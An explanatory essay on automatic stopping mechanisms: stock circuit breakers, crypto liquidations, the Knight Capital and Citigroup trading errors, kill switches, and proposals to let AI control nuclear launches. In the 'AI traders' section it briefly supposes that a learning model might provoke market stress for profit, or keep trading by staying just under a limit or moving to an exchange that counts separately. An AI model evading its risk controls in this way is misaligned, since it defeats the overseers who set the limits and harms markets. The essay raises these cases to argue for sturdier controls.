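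The market-wide circuit breaker first stopped trading under the current rules on 9 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and did so again on the 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening bell, before most of the stocks in it had completed their opening auctions.

The mechanism worked as intended. All of the more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange was slower because its staff halted futures by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

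It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed investors. The MWCB Working Group found that prices became less erratic after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had probably helped without doing harm. But nobody can see how the same days would have gone without halts, and the group was assessing its members' own rules. The market still closed 12 per cent down on the 16th. If shares are really worth less, a halt only delays the fall, and Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked whether so many pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock", according to MIT Sloan.

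### China's four days

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The market reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour in total. The authorities then suspended the rules, which had been in force for four trading days.

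China's thresholds were close to those that had failed in New York in 1997, when trading halted after falls of about 4.5 and 7 per cent. In both cases, a small further fall after the first pause would close the market for the day, so investors who wanted to sell had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied prices, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days and concluded that the halts had failed. The Chinese market was already falling, so some of the selling would have happened without them.

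### The magnet effect

Investors who expect a trading halt can cause it by selling early to avoid being trapped, because their selling pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that it can happen even if all investors are rational.

In one model of trading halts, some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow money to buy extra shares. While the market is open, they can sell gradually as prices fall and so keep their debts covered. They can't do this during a halt, so they have to reduce their borrowing before it starts. They sell to more pessimistic investors, who will pay only a low price. As prices near the threshold that triggers a halt, they therefore move towards the pessimists' valuation, and small pieces of bad news have larger effects.

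Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and has borrowed $90 million to buy them. If prices fall 10 per cent before it can sell, it has nothing left. If the market is sure to stay open, the fund can wait until prices have fallen 2 or 3 per cent before it starts selling. But if trading might stop at any moment and resume with prices 10 per cent lower, it should sell now, even if its managers think the shares are cheap.

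In the model, prices swing more near the threshold, sharp falls become more likely than sharp rises, and trading surges. Chen and colleagues found support for these predictions in market data. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that a circuit breaker's "own presence actually raises the likelihood of reaching the triggering price". If so, regulators can't judge a threshold by counting how often prices would have reached it in the past, because investors in those years were not trying to sell ahead of a halt.

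Studies of March 2020 suggest there was no magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March and turned back before reaching the 7 per cent threshold. On 16 March it fell 12.18 per cent without reaching the 13 per cent threshold. This is weak evidence, because a magnet effect would make a halt more likely but not certain. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy falls overnight, so there was little trading near the threshold to study beforehand. The exception was 18 March, when prices slid towards the threshold over a couple of hours.

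Research by the World Federation of Exchanges is more convincing and used detailed records of trades and quotes. It found that just before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell. However, the federation's members run circuit breakers, so they have an interest in the result. The sample also covers only four days in one country. How strongly an approaching halt encourages selling probably depends on the design. A 15-minute pause with the next threshold six percentage points away gives investors less reason to rush than China's rules did.

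*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as the standard tool for stopping a run, in which investors sell because they expect others to sell, but calls them "ill-understood and understudied". Circuit breakers have been in use for more than 30 years, yet regulators still set their thresholds largely by trial and error.

### Crypto liquidations without a common halt

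Cryptocurrency markets have plenty of automatic selling but no market-wide halt. Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on a price with mostly borrowed exposure. A trader might deposit $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position in Bitcoin. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange automatically closes the position before then. This process, called liquidation, keeps the exchange solvent, as *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains. The forced sale can push the price low enough to close the next trader's position. These traders can't stop the sales in a crisis, whereas portfolio insurers could abandon their rule.

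On 10 October 2025 the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. Within 24 hours, cryptocurrency exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions, the most ever in a day, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the cascade to 20.50 UTC, when the American stock market had been closed for 50 minutes.

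If an exchange can't sell a failing position quickly enough, the loss can exceed the trader's deposit. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that crypto exchanges often can't recover the money later from traders who hold their own assets, so their rules have to restore solvency immediately. They do this by auto-deleveraging, which means closing winning traders' positions so that the exchange stops owing them more. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way on 10 October, in an episode concentrated between 21.16 and 21.21 UTC. Some traders hold a winning bet to offset losses elsewhere, and auto-deleveraging can remove that protection in the middle of a crash.

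These rules probably protected the exchanges, but it is hard to say how much they added to the fall. According to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), Binance, another large exchange, no longer publishes detailed records of individual liquidations, so researchers must infer them from other data. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* classes the process as "subcritical", meaning that each liquidation set off fewer than one other on average. In the formula for portfolio insurance, this means k is below 1. The chain would have died out by itself, but it could still have greatly enlarged the initial shock.

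A crypto exchange that halted trading alone would take a serious risk. Prices would keep moving on other exchanges, and by the time it reopened, many of its traders might owe more than they had deposited. Each exchange therefore has reason to keep liquidating traders' positions, even if all of them would be safer pausing together. American stock exchanges avoid this problem by halting at the same moment, on a signal from one shared index. Crypto exchanges would have to agree on such a signal and on who could enforce it across many countries and at any hour.

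## Knight Capital and the trading kill switch

A trading firm can stop its own orders without its rivals' agreement by using a kill switch. This control cancels the firm's orders and blocks new ones when a person activates it or the firm passes a preset limit. Unlike a circuit breaker, which responds to prices, it responds to what one firm is doing. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had no such preset limit on the system that sent its orders to the market. It lost more than $460 million on positions it built up in about 45 minutes.

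### The eighth server

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the loss to a routine software update. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, so Knight had to install new code on the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed because Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work.

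The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. For the new programme, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

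Between about 8.01 am and 9.30, when the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff almost immediately noticed a large position building up, but they couldn't quickly trace it because the account collected trades from several sources. The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they took the often sensible step of going back to the old version, removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old version was the problem, so incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

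By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy in 80 companies, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

### What an automatic limit would have saved

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If the losses had accrued evenly, a limit that stopped the router after one minute would have saved about $450 million, and one that stopped it after five minutes about $409 million.

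The even-rate figures are a simplification and may well understate what an early stop was worth. Knight lost the money on the positions it ended up with, and a large unwanted position usually costs more per share to get rid of than a small one. If the cost per share rises in proportion to the position, and the position grows steadily, the total loss grows with the square of the time. Five minutes is a ninth of 45, so stopping then would have left a loss of 1/81 of the total, or less than $6 million. The failed repair probably also made the later minutes worse than the early ones.

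Knight had set a $2 million limit, counting purchases and short sales together, on the account where the trades piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. If they had grown at an even rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on staff to watch it and didn't display account limits, so staff had to know them already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

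By the threshold formula, Knight needed little evidence to justify stopping. Suppose a needless ten-minute stop would have cost it $1 million in lost business. Five minutes after the opening, stopping could still have saved about $409 million, so it made sense if there was at least a 1 in 410 chance that the orders were a mistake. What staff could see suggested a far higher chance than that, but according to the SEC, they lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

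### What the switch does

The simplest measure a kill switch can use is gross exposure, the total value of everything a firm has bought and sold. Net exposure takes the difference between purchases and sales in each company's shares, then adds up those differences. Suppose a firm buys 100 shares at $10 and sells 40 of them, then sells short 100 shares of another company at $5 and buys back 20. Its gross exposure is $2,000, and its net exposure is $600 plus $400, or $1,000. A market maker, which buys and sells all day and tries to end the day holding few shares, can have huge gross exposure on a busy day even when nothing has gone wrong. A net limit suits it better, but would miss a faulty program that kept buying and selling the same share at a loss.

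Exchanges offer both manual and automatic kill switches. Under the New York Stock Exchange rule described in the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020), a trading firm can set a daily gross limit that includes orders still waiting to trade. The firm chooses in advance whether the exchange will respond to a breach of the limit by sending a warning, blocking new orders, or blocking new orders and canceling most of those waiting. The firm can also tell the exchange at any time to cancel its orders or block new ones. It can give these powers to its clearing firm, the company that settles its trades and bears the risk if the trading firm can't pay.

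Nasdaq emails a firm when it has used 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 per cent of its limit. At 100 per cent, the exchange closes the firm's order-entry connections and cancels its open orders. The firm can also trigger this manually by lowering its limit below what it has already traded.

None of these switches undoes a completed trade. If Knight had stopped after five minutes, it would still have owned whatever it had bought by then. Some waiting orders can also remain active. In New York, the automatic version does not cancel auction-only orders, so the firm has to cancel them separately. CME Group's *Kill Switch* does not cancel "mass quotes", which are batches of prices that market makers offer together.

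A kill switch at one exchange also doesn't cover a firm's trading elsewhere. Nasdaq runs three American share markets and counts a firm's trading on each separately, leaving out orders it has passed on to other exchanges. A firm with a $100 million limit on each market could therefore reach a total of $300 million before all three had stopped it.

A person usually has to act before trading can restart. Nasdaq requires a telephone call. The futures switch described in Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* stays on until the exchange's trade desk resets it or the system restarts for the next trading session. In New York, a firm that has been automatically blocked must consent before it can trade again, and so must its clearing firm if the two have arranged that.

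### What the law requires

Knight was already legally required to have automatic limits. The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify them every year.

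Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had too few checks on the orders that left it. Comparing the orders going in with those coming out would have exposed the fault quickly. Ten months earlier, one of its trading desks had used leftover test data to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send faulty orders. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case over the August losses, which was the agency's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

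Exchanges and trading firms proposed another safeguard soon after the accident. The Industry Working Group's *SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012) called for mandatory limits on each firm's net exposure at every exchange. The group argued that circuit breakers had not helped because prices "did not dislocate significantly". That understates the damage, since the SEC found that 37 stocks moved more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. But the point about circuit breakers is sound, because they can miss a gradual price move.

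The New York Stock Exchange's own limits are optional, and the exchange says they don't replace a firm's duties under the Market Access Rule. In June 2024 it proposed another optional limit, a cap on the overall rate of a firm's orders (SEC, 2024). This would address the most obvious symptom of Knight's 2012 failure, the high rate of orders.

EU law is more explicit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange they use. They must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise they could stop a fault only by stopping everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, says that a single decision must be enough to trigger the cancellation,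 even if the firm has no single button for it.

The same regulation requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. It also requires a cap on how many times a strategy can repeat, after which the system must switch off until a designated person turns it back on. A cap like that could have stopped Power Peg. Firms must also have a plan for their remaining orders and positions, and be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

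### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Trading controls can work and still let an error through. On 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

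The trader checked one field that should have shown the total value. Its price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. A window then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 lines visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of those with a click.

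The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, leaving $196 billion. Citigroup's trading system rejected another $7 billion and passed $189 billion to an algorithm designed to spread the sales over the day. Further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion after they had begun to trade, leaving about $25 billion free to continue.

At 9.07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen, saw a large and growing short position, and went back to find the mistake. It took several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 9.10, about 14 minutes after it began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost $48 million.

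Citigroup sold only 0.3 per cent of the mistaken order, partly because of its controls but in large part because the algorithm sold slowly, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake. A program built to sell immediately could have done far more harm in those 14 minutes.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. The bank's New York desk had used one since 2013 and had it set at $4 billion, but nobody had installed one in London. London's limit on each individual share was $2 billion, which was too high to be very useful, and the bank later cut it to $250 million. Another control suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far. Staff had loosened it from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

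The people watching for such errors didn't help either. The team that normally monitored the trading system was on leave. The colleagues covering for it were ringing other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen, and they did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and it sent an email about the rest 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

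The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined it a further £33.9 million. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the regulator had repeatedly told Citigroup since 2018 that its trading controls were poor. It also found that traders in another part of the business had weakened one order-size limit as a control by changing it 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

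### The costs of stopping

Stopping trading can leave a firm exposed to losses. Suppose a market maker has just bought $50 million of shares and has an order waiting to sell futures as a hedge. If the switch cancels that order and the market falls 2 per cent, the firm loses $1 million that the hedge would have offset. Some brokers offer a "close only" setting, which lets a stopped firm reduce its positions but not add to them. Hedgeweek advises trading firms to ask about it. The setting works well if the firm can send the closing orders by another route. Knight could hardly have trusted the same router to sell the shares it had bought by mistake. An exchange may also be unable to tell which orders reduce a firm's risk, because the positions they offset may be held elsewhere.

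A bigger worry is that many switches might trip at once. On a frantic day every firm trades more, so several may reach their gross limits within minutes of each other. The market would then lose buyers just when they were needed, as it did in the flash crash of 2010. The Industry Working Group suggested raising limits on busy days to avoid false alarms. That would help, but a fault on a busy day could then do more damage before the switch stopped it. Warnings well before the limit seem better, because a healthy firm can respond by asking for a higher limit, while a faulty one is still some way from reaching its own.

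Firms may also avoid the switch because they lose business when they stop trading. Markets Media's *Stronger trading safeguards needed* reports a concern that firms would be reluctant to cut themselves off and would set their thresholds accordingly. The New York Stock Exchange expects its official market makers to set limits high enough that they never trigger a block, since a blocked market maker can't trade for itself in the auctions it is supposed to run. According to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, panellists at a meeting two months after Knight's accident wanted time to explain themselves before anyone stopped them. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-minute delay would have cost $51 million.

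These objections are weak reasons to go without a kill switch, because Knight's losses were hundreds of times larger than any plausible cost of a short interruption. They do support designing the switch carefully and letting it stop one algorithm or desk before it stops the whole firm.

### AI traders

Regulators have mostly used existing controls to manage trading by AI. Britain's conduct regulator said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on the ones it had. The EU regulation applies to trading algorithms in general, so a firm can't escape it by replacing a hand-written program with a trained model.

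In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that AI models might lead many firms to take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

A preset limit has an advantage here because it can block an order to sell $10 billion of shares without anyone having to understand why a model placed it. Limits do less to address the committee's first worry, since firms could together overwhelm the market while each stayed within its own limit. A model that learns from experience might also learn to keep trading by staying just below a limit, or by moving to an exchange that counts separately. Firms can make this harder by setting one limit across all exchanges and keeping it in software that the model cannot change. Testing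 is a less certain safeguard. EU rules require firms to test that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", but a model that keeps learning may behave differently after the test.

### Stopping and striking

A kill switch and an automatic weapon both act on a preset condition without waiting for a person. But if a kill switch stops trading by mistake, the firm remains intact, and its staff can check what happened and resume trading. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not call its missile back. A mistaken strike may also provoke a real attack, turning a false alarm into a war.

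This difference affects how many people or machines should have the power. Suppose three independent monitors each miss 10 per cent of real faults and give a false alarm on 1 day in 100. If any one of them can act alone, they miss 1 fault in 1,000 but act needlessly on about 3 days in 100. If all three must agree, they act needlessly once in a million days but miss about 27 per cent of real faults. A trading firm should normally prefer the first arrangement, and a nuclear power should insist on something much closer to the second. Citigroup would have done better if any of the people who saw the alerts had been able, and expected, to stop the order alone.

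Automatic stopping is safe only if the stopped state is safe. That is roughly true of a broker with few open positions, but not of a warship under attack. The *Stark*'s gun was on standby when the missiles hit. An enemy may also try to trigger a switch that disables a defence, because doing so would disarm the ship. Stopping a weapon that guards against missiles therefore needs better evidence than stopping a share-trading program, and the crew needs a quick way to turn it back on.

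Restarting most trading systems should be done more cautiously than stopping them. The fault may still be there when the system regains control, and Knight's failed repair shows how easily people under pressure can misjudge the cause. New York's rule accounts for this by requiring a clearing firm to get a trading firm's consent before restarting it, even if the clearing firm has the power to stop it alone.

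## Automated nuclear threats and the proposal for an American dead hand

Soviet commanders apparently turned down a fully automatic nuclear trigger, and no country is known to have adopted one since. But in August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States should consider letting artificial intelligence order its nuclear response. Both taught nuclear deterrence and command, and they wanted the system for defence. Other researchers have since asked whether an aggressor could use such a system to frighten its opponents into backing down.

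### Deciding before detecting

Lowther and McGiffin worried about "attack-time compression", the loss of decision time as missiles become faster and harder to detect. They quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might strike six minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles ride up on a rocket and then manoeuvre through the atmosphere, and their target can stay unclear until the last few seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and by roundabout routes, so radar may miss them.

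At present, officers detect an attack, the president decides on a response, and the forces receive their orders. Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the president choose a response to each kind of attack in advance. Software would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces.

They stressed that their system would go well beyond Perimeter because it would act on its own assessment of the incoming missiles. It could therefore launch on warning, before anything had exploded, without a decision by the president and with nobody in a position to refuse.

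They also described three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they also had little time to respond and might agree to arms control. The second and third alternatives would make the reciprocal fear of surprise attack much worse, so the computer proposal seems less extreme by comparison.

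The authors also had doubts about the computer. They noted that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but that it cannot practise nuclear war that way. They thought AI might ease the time problem only "to a small degree". After mostly hostile replies, Lowther (2019) explained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that they had chosen a provocative title to draw attention to a neglected system, and that AI was only one of their four options. That describes the article fairly, although Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, thought they clearly favoured the AI option.

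### Which missiles leave too little time

The new missiles cause different problems, and a faster decision solves few of them. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) pointed out that a glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives the president more time. The president can't tell where it will land, but probably knows how many are coming. Stealthy cruise missiles may give no warning at all, in which case a computer that decides instantly doesn't help, because it has no information about the attack.

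A missile that arrives in six minutes is the strongest argument for automation. At five times the speed of sound, it would cover roughly 550 kilometres in that time, so it would have to be launched from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near the coast. It could reach Washington but not the missile silos, which are farther inland. The danger is therefore decapitation, the loss of the leaders who can order a response, and the country mainly needs somebody who can still give an order an hour later.

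American submarines could carry out that order. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a country with a secure second-strike capability can probably tolerate having somewhat less time to decide, because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin objected that relying on retaliation means accepting a first strike and the deaths of many Americans. But an automatic launch could save those people only by deterring the attack, which the submarines already do.

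Lowther's better argument is that submarines need orders, which might not reach them if both the peacetime command network and the sturdier one meant to survive an attack failed before the president had chosen a response. O'Brien suggested cheaper remedies, including mobile command posts, spare communication links and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. He also suggested giving submarine captains a "Letter of Last Resort", a British practice in which the prime minister leaves sealed instructions for use if the government has been destroyed. The letter is also a form of pre-delegation and carries the same risks as Eisenhower's instructions, but the captain can wait for days and look for other evidence before opening it.

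### One mistake in a thousand years

An automatic system would turn a convincing false alarm into a nuclear war. Horowitz worried that the next Petrov might trust the computer, "or that there is no Petrov". Keeping an officer to approve the launch might not help much. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they believed it anyway, and afterwards told the researchers that there had been other evidence, when there was none.

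A system that launched by mistake only once in 1,000 years, on average, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war over 50 years of service. Engineers could not establish by ordinary testing that the error rate was that low. To be 95 per cent confident, they would need to watch the system run for about 3,000 years without a mistake.

Horowitz pointed out that nobody has real data on nuclear attacks between countries, so developers would have to train a warning algorithm entirely on simulated ones. Simulations can include only the attacks and faults that somebody has thought of, and the people who tested the Soviet warning satellites had evidently not thought of the sunlight that caused a false alarm in 1983. A warning algorithm's input would also be less reliable than a Go program's, which always shows the true position of the stones. O'Brien added that an enemy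 would feed the sensors false data before a war and destroy some of them once it began.

Lowther replied that critics expected perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress. He wrote that the United States had avoided disaster through layers of safeguards and that AI would need the same. He also expected AI to improve quickly, and he was right. But even better software has no real attacks to learn from. The layers are also a problem, because the ones that helped in June 1980 were people, who need minutes to check a warning. Software can check one in milliseconds, but its layers may all rely on the same faulty sensor.

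The Pentagon showed no interest at the time. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran its AI centre, called himself the strongest supporter of using AI across the department but made an exception for nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

### A threat that nobody has to carry out

Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. A government might also want an automatic system for coercion, which means using threats to make another country act or refrain from acting. For example, it could seize a neighbour's territory and threaten to use nuclear weapons against anyone who intervened.

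Such threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying them out would be close to suicide. A computer doesn't take that into account unless somebody programs it to. In principle, then, a leader who lets a computer control the launch has bound himself in the way Schelling described. An article in War on the Rocks cites the argument that an enemy has less reason to probe a leader's resolve if the response is largely automatic.

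In *Delegating Destruction*, Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea with surveys in Britain. Both oppose automating launches, and Horowitz is also the critic of the dead hand proposal mentioned above. They predicted that people would find an automated threat more believable than one that left the decision to a leader, be more willing to give in to it, and think an accident more likely.

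### Estonia in 2030

The respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 in which Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is attacking his forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft.

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of two versions. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would, and Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Respondents who read this version were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on.

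Everyone then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. The average estimate was 12.3 percentage points higher for the automated threat than for the threat that Putin controlled. More people also strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated (20 per cent, against 10.9 per cent). They put the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher for the automated threat.

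A second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might have an override. People still found the automated threat more believable. They also seemed more willing to back down, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later summary for a general audience, puts the effect on the public's belief at "over 13 percentage points". The figure probably comes from the second survey, because the summary mentions over 1,000 citizens. Either way, it is the change in people's average estimate of the danger, not the percentage of people who changed their minds.

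### Readier to back down, but no more convinced

In October 2024, 117 members of parliament answered a shorter version of the survey. Because the sample was small, Schwartz and Horowitz showed every MP both threats in random order instead of dividing them into two groups. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier draft, gives the fuller results and shows that the MPs first read a vaguer warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons.

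| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to whether MPs believed the threat, and the difference in accident risk was also small enough to be chance. But support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when a computer would decide, equivalent to ten or eleven MPs. The journal article gives a p-value of about .02, so if automation had no effect, a difference this large would occur about one time in 50. The main text doesn't give a margin of error, but a rough calculation from the p-value puts the plausible range at about 1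 to 17 points.

This result fits poorly with the theory that automation would make people back down by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, partly because nobody can bargain with it, and so acted more cautiously. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine.

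In a more specific version of the bargaining explanation, if Putin decides whether to strike, NATO can cross the line slightly, watch how he reacts and stop. But it can't learn anything by testing a computer that fires at the first aircraft it detects. An MP could therefore think the two threats equally likely to end in a nuclear strike and still be less willing to defy the automated one.

Luck could also explain part of the result, since only one of the three questions the MPs answered produced a clear difference. With three independent questions and the usual threshold of 1 in 20, there is about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false positive. The second public survey found no clear effect on backing down, which is another reason for caution.

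Even at face value, automation mattered less to MPs than the mention of nuclear weapons. Moving from the vague warning to an explicit nuclear threat raised their reluctance by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and automating the threat added only 0.18. Putin could get most of the benefit by making an explicit nuclear threat without automating it.

### Proving that the computer is in charge

The respondents were also safe at home. In a real crisis, ministers would have advisers, allies and intelligence, and their decision on whether to abandon Estonia would affect every other NATO guarantee. A survey can show which way automation shifts opinion, but it does not reliably show how much automation would influence a government.

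A bigger limitation is that Schwartz and Horowitz told people that the system existed and was on. They did this deliberately, to compare both threats in a strong form, but proving this to an enemy is the hardest part of the aggressor's job, and a government can't easily do it. Publishing the software might show an enemy how to defeat it, and the published version might not be the one in use. A test launch would show that the machinery can fire by itself, but not that it is switched on today. Perimeter's 1984 test didn't show American intelligence even that the system could fire by itself.

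The aggressor also has to prove that there is no hidden off switch. Leaders have good reason to keep one, and their enemies know it. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that if leaders would refuse to hand any decision to a computer, it would presumably be the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The article acknowledges Perimeter as a counterexample, but Perimeter is a weak one if an officer in the bunker still had to act.

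The Estonian trigger condition makes the claim even harder to believe. Russian radar would have to distinguish a NATO strike aircraft from a patrol plane or an airliner near a war zone, and the first mistake could start a nuclear war that Putin did not want. Patriot crews have shot down friendly aircraft after similar misidentifications.

If automated threats work, governments will be tempted to bluff. Suppose that 100 governments face such a crisis, 5 automate and announce it, and another 30 announce it falsely. Only one announcement in seven would then be true. If the 12.3-point effect in the first survey shrank in proportion, it would fall below 2 points.

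Schwartz and Horowitz think a country's claim to have automated its nuclear threats could work without being certain, because even a modest chance that it is true might frighten people. That is plausible, but their surveys didn't test it. They suggest the claim would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or was known to distrust his own officers. A public announcement might help, because he would lose face if it turned out to be false, and the other side's spies might confirm it. They also think recent progress in AI has made it easier to believe that a country could build such a system, but this helps leaders who are bluffing as much as those who are telling the truth.

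### Medvedev and the Dead Hand

Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made his taunt about the Dead Hand during a public quarrel with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025. Trump had given Russia until 8 August to end its invasion of Ukraine or face tougher sanctions, and Medvedev called the ultimatum a "step towards war". Trump then mocked Russia's "dead" economy and warned Medvedev that he was entering dangerous territory.

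Medvedev replied on Telegram on 31 July. He told Trump to remember his favourite films about the "walking dead" and how dangerous the "dead hand", "which supposedly does not exist in nature", could be, as translated in Militarnyi's *Response to Russia’s Nuclear Blackmail*. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions". Meduza's *Trump orders two nuclear submarines to appropriate regions after Russian Security Council* (2025) quotes him as saying this was "just in case these foolish and inflammatory statements are more than just that".

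Trump didn't say which statement had prompted his submarine order, so it may not have been the Dead Hand remark. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines as Putin tight-lipped on White House peace* (2025) links the order to the "step towards war" remark instead. Trump also didn't say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power. As The Moscow Times' *Trump deploys nuclear submarines in row with Russia* (2025) notes, the United States always keeps nuclear-armed submarines on patrol, so the order may have changed very little.

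Three days later, the Kremlin played the matter down and urged caution with nuclear rhetoric (Shelton, 2025, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*). In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, Lavikainen (2025) found it unclear what the order involved but thought the strong signal was useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion.

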